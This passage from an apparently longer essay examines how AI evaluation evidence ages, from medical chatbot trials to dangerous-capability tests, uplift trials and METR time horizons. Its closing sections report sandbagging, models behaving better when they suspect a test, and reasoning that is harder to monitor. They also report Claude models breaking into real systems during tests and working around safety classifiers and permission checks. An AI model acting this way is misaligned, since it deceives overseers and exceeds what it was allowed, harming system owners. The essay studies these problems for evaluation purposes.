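Researchers could analyse each version separately, but they would need many more cases. By the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in errors from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 independent cases per arm. Doing this for all three versions would take about 20,000 per arm in total, and more after allowing for clustering by clinician. A large health system could collect that many if the outcome was quick to judge, but it would be much harder if each patient needed six months of follow-up, because a version might no longer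 be in use by the time its patients finished follow-up.

A simpler compromise is to choose the newest suitable model when the trial is registered, allow one planned update, and compare the two versions locally before switching. This would prevent the trial from starting with an outdated model, though it would not produce reliable evidence about every version.

### Living reviews

Systematic reviews are often even more out of date than trials. Of the reviews that named a model, 65% named only discontinued model families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore published the code for their own survey so anyone can rerun it as new studies appear. Johnson and colleagues also want more frequent updates and think AI could help by screening new papers for relevance.

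Frequent updates would remove the delay of writing a review, but a review can't be more current than the studies it covers. If the latest good trial tested GPT-4, a review updated today would still be about GPT-4. Its recent date might even make the evidence look newer than it is, unless the review showed the age of each tested model. Reviewers could also separate results by version to check whether effects change between versions, but only if the original studies reported the version and date.

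### Findings that outlast the model

Some results still hold after a model's successor comes out. Iacono divides claims by how quickly they are likely to go out of date. Scores and rankings can change with the next release, while refusals, speed and cost can change whenever the developer alters the product. Patterns of error may persist even when the average score improves. Findings about trust, learning and how an organisation works usually last longer. He proposes this order but has not tested it.

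Several of the studies described earlier found problems that don't disappear when a developer releases a better model. Patients left out important symptoms, clinicians ignored useful warnings that were easy to overlook, and Thai nurses had to take photographs in poor light. A hospital would therefore be wrong to dismiss these studies just because they tested older models.

But such findings depend partly on the technology. People may leave out less information if the chatbot asks better questions, and poor light matters less if a new system can read darker photographs. A researcher who expects a finding to outlast the model should therefore explain why and describe what kind of improvement would make it obsolete.

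That would also help researchers decide what to repeat. In the Oxford trial, participants named a relevant condition about 53% as often as the chatbots mentioned one. If a new model mentioned one in 85% of conversations and this ratio stayed the same, about 45% of its users would name a relevant condition. A study with 200 people could check that prediction to within about seven points. If the result was much higher or lower, the way people use the advice would have changed along with the model, and researchers would need to study that again too.

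## Tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is the reassurance

A hospital wants a model with a high score. When developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or automate AI research, they hope for a low one, because it supports releasing the model. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A model that could give dangerous help could also do the tasks in the test.
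2. The model did as well on the test as it can.
3. Its score was low.

If all three are true, the model can't give that help. If the score is high, this argument for safety fails, but that doesn't show that the model is dangerous, just as full marks on a driving theory test don't show that someone can drive. Showing that the model is dangerous would require a different premise, that any model able to do the test tasks could also give dangerous help. That premise could be false, because the test may leave out obstacles such as hands-on laboratory work.

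A pass is less alarming the more often harmless models pass too. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99% of the time. If only 5% of harmless models pass, a fail lowers that chance to about 0.1%, and a pass raises it to 69%. Once 95% of harmless models pass, the developer learns almost nothing from a pass, because the chance stays at about 10%.

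Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes a test of whether the model can run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

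### Biological weapons

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. These are the results of the automated tests for the lower threshold:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
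|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221 (experts' average) |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 pathogens |

The virology questions show that a test for dangerous capabilities can stop being reassuring long before models reach the maximum score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1, more than twice the experts' score, so the test can't rule out expert-level knowledge of this kind. It also barely separates recent models. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, but on an older version of the test Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56.

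Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test, although the result looks reassuring. The test's automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so a low score may not show that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model crosses the lower threshold and, as a precaution, treats it as if it does. The company uses programs that screen conversations as they happen, limits who can get exemptions, pays people who find ways around the safeguards, and protects the model from theft. The case for release therefore rests on the safeguards rather than on the model lacking the dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the biology and cybersecurity safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to everyone.

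For the higher threshold, Anthropic relies mainly on expert judgement. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave a 4, so this measure is not yet saturated. But the chemists' disagreement suggests that a rating depends heavily on who works with the model, and a different panel might have included someone who got more help from it.

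In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is some evidence that a model can make up for missing expertise, although five teams is a very small sample.

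Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This is weak evidence because no team worked without it. In the Nigerian clinics, health workers overwhelmingly said a model's feedback helped, yet the physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold, because it rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only experts notice. In June 2026, Anthropic called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than it had been for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

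In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2, the next version, falls short of the higher threshold. But Mowshowitz describes such decisions as "a function of vibes" and reasonably asks what result would have led to a different one. In the exercises for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a developer doesn't set a threshold in advance, it can emphasise whichever number supports release.

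*Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes a policy the company adopted in February that puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail capability limits and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can account for each test's flaws, but outsiders will find it harder to predict or dispute.

### Trials with novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people who lack expertise. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only ordinary sources such as web searches. Experts grade the written plans without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario.

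Such trials measure whether people can use a model's answers, which saturated tests don't. In the Oxford trial, people who used a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot did alone, and novices planning something much harder than when to see a doctor might also fail to use good answers. But the trials can detect only large effects unless they have many participants. By the formula for clinical trials given earlier, detecting a rise in adequate plans from 10% to 30% takes about 60 people per group, and detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. The trials also take a lot of work, and Anthropic says it may leave them out for models that don't advance the frontier.

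A bigger problem is that researchers can't test the harmful outcome itself, because they can't let volunteers build a weapon to see how many succeed. A hospital system, by contrast, can randomly assign clinics to use a chatbot and count how many patients recover. A weapons trial has to stop at a written plan or use a harmless substitute task, such as defending a crop. Someone then has to judge how well success on the substitute predicts success with a weapon, and a larger budget wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

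### Cyberattacks and repeated attempts

In cybersecurity, Anthropic no longer argues that its best models are too weak to be dangerous. It reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released and substantially outperformed Opus 5 on tests including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym. The company released Fable 5.1 with programs that block risky requests and, because they are set cautiously, some harmless ones. Fable is still allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps defenders as well as attackers.

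Even a low average score would be weak reassurance here, because tests can miss rare successes and an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at an attack once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each task in its main test suite six times. A model that succeeds at a task 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of failing all six runs (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

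Tests of safeguards have the same problem. Anthropic found no critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but a run of failed attacks can't rule out rare successes. By the 3/n rule, if n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

### Automated AI research and METR's time horizons

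The worry about AI research is that models could speed up the development of still more capable models beyond what people can oversee. METR measures progress towards this with time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the time they take serves as each task's difficulty. METR then fits a curve for each model:

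P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When t equals H, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, not the time the model takes, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

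A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If β is 0.6, an invented value, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 95% of one-hour tasks and would reach 98% only on tasks of about 18 minutes or less. METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Such unreliability limits how much research a model can take over, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only one success.

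*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR needed the new tasks because models had nearly saturated the old ones, and estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. A developer could not have shown from this result that the model's horizon was below 40 hours, even though the best estimate was 12.

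Testing models on longer tasks takes more skilled work because people have to do the tasks too. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that took eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Having three people attempt each of 30 tasks at the current horizon of 27 hours would take about 2,400 hours. If the trend continues for another year, the horizon will be about 270 hours, and an equivalent set of tasks will take about 24,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work for one person. Each attempt would last almost seven working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by more than a third.

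Time horizons depend on how long people are assumed to take on the tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the 27-hour figure as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the same tenfold increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability.

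Research also involves work that no program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are far from saturated, so low scores on them can still be reassuring, but a person has to judge every answer.

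Figures from inside companies also suggest that checkable tasks overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of horizon come from different tasks, but METR also describes its tasks as cleaner than most real work. The difference matters less for a release decision than it seems, because a developer that wants to rule out a danger should worry about the longer estimate unless it has good evidence for the shorter one.

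### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic's threshold for AI research doesn't depend on a benchmark score. The company decided that Mythos 5.1 was below it because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Such judgements require information that only the company has. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic answered, an interview with a researcher and one task. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

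METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders can't check this assessment the way they can rerun a public benchmark, even a flawed one.

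*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result: capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz therefore objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold. The figures don't settle the dispute. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, for example, AI alone would have raised the pace 1.6 times if the overall rate doubled, which is below the threshold, but 2.2 times at the top of the interval, which is above it.

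A less secretive alternative is to measure how much improvement a budget buys. The Decoder describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people achieve more for the money than an AI agent does. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The result is an amount of progress instead of a pass or fail, so models don't reach a perfect score as they do on ordinary tests.

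### Releases every few weeks

As in medicine, new models arrive faster than developers build new tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision about Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for novel weapons dated from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 between that date and September. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and skips some models.

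Developers save time by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic reported that it had applied existing protections to Opus 5 after judging that the model posed no greater chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5. This comparison works well for weaker models if the tests can still tell models apart. However, it can't rule out dangerous capabilities in the most capable model, because there is no stronger earlier model to compare it with. Modest increases can also add up to a large one without any single release seeming like the point to stop.

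### Models that recognise a test

A low score is also misleading if the model could have done better. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse test questions too, so Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without that training. More worryingly, a model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluators look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. But this check depends on the written reasoning showing what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its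 reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging.

Tests of a model's behavior can also mislead when the model recognizes them as tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) replayed a cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or behaved better because they suspected a test.

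Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 10% of real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them. Testers would see the behaviour in only 1% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind would just make that misleading figure more precise. Test recognition favours release by making a model look less dangerous than it is, just as contamination of medical benchmarks does by making a model look more competent.

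A model can also mistake reality for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted the evidence that their surroundings were real. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after disclosures of such incidents.

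Monitoring models in real use avoids the problem of artificial tests. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A test with 1,000 cases would probably miss behaviour that rare, even if the model did not detect that it was being tested.
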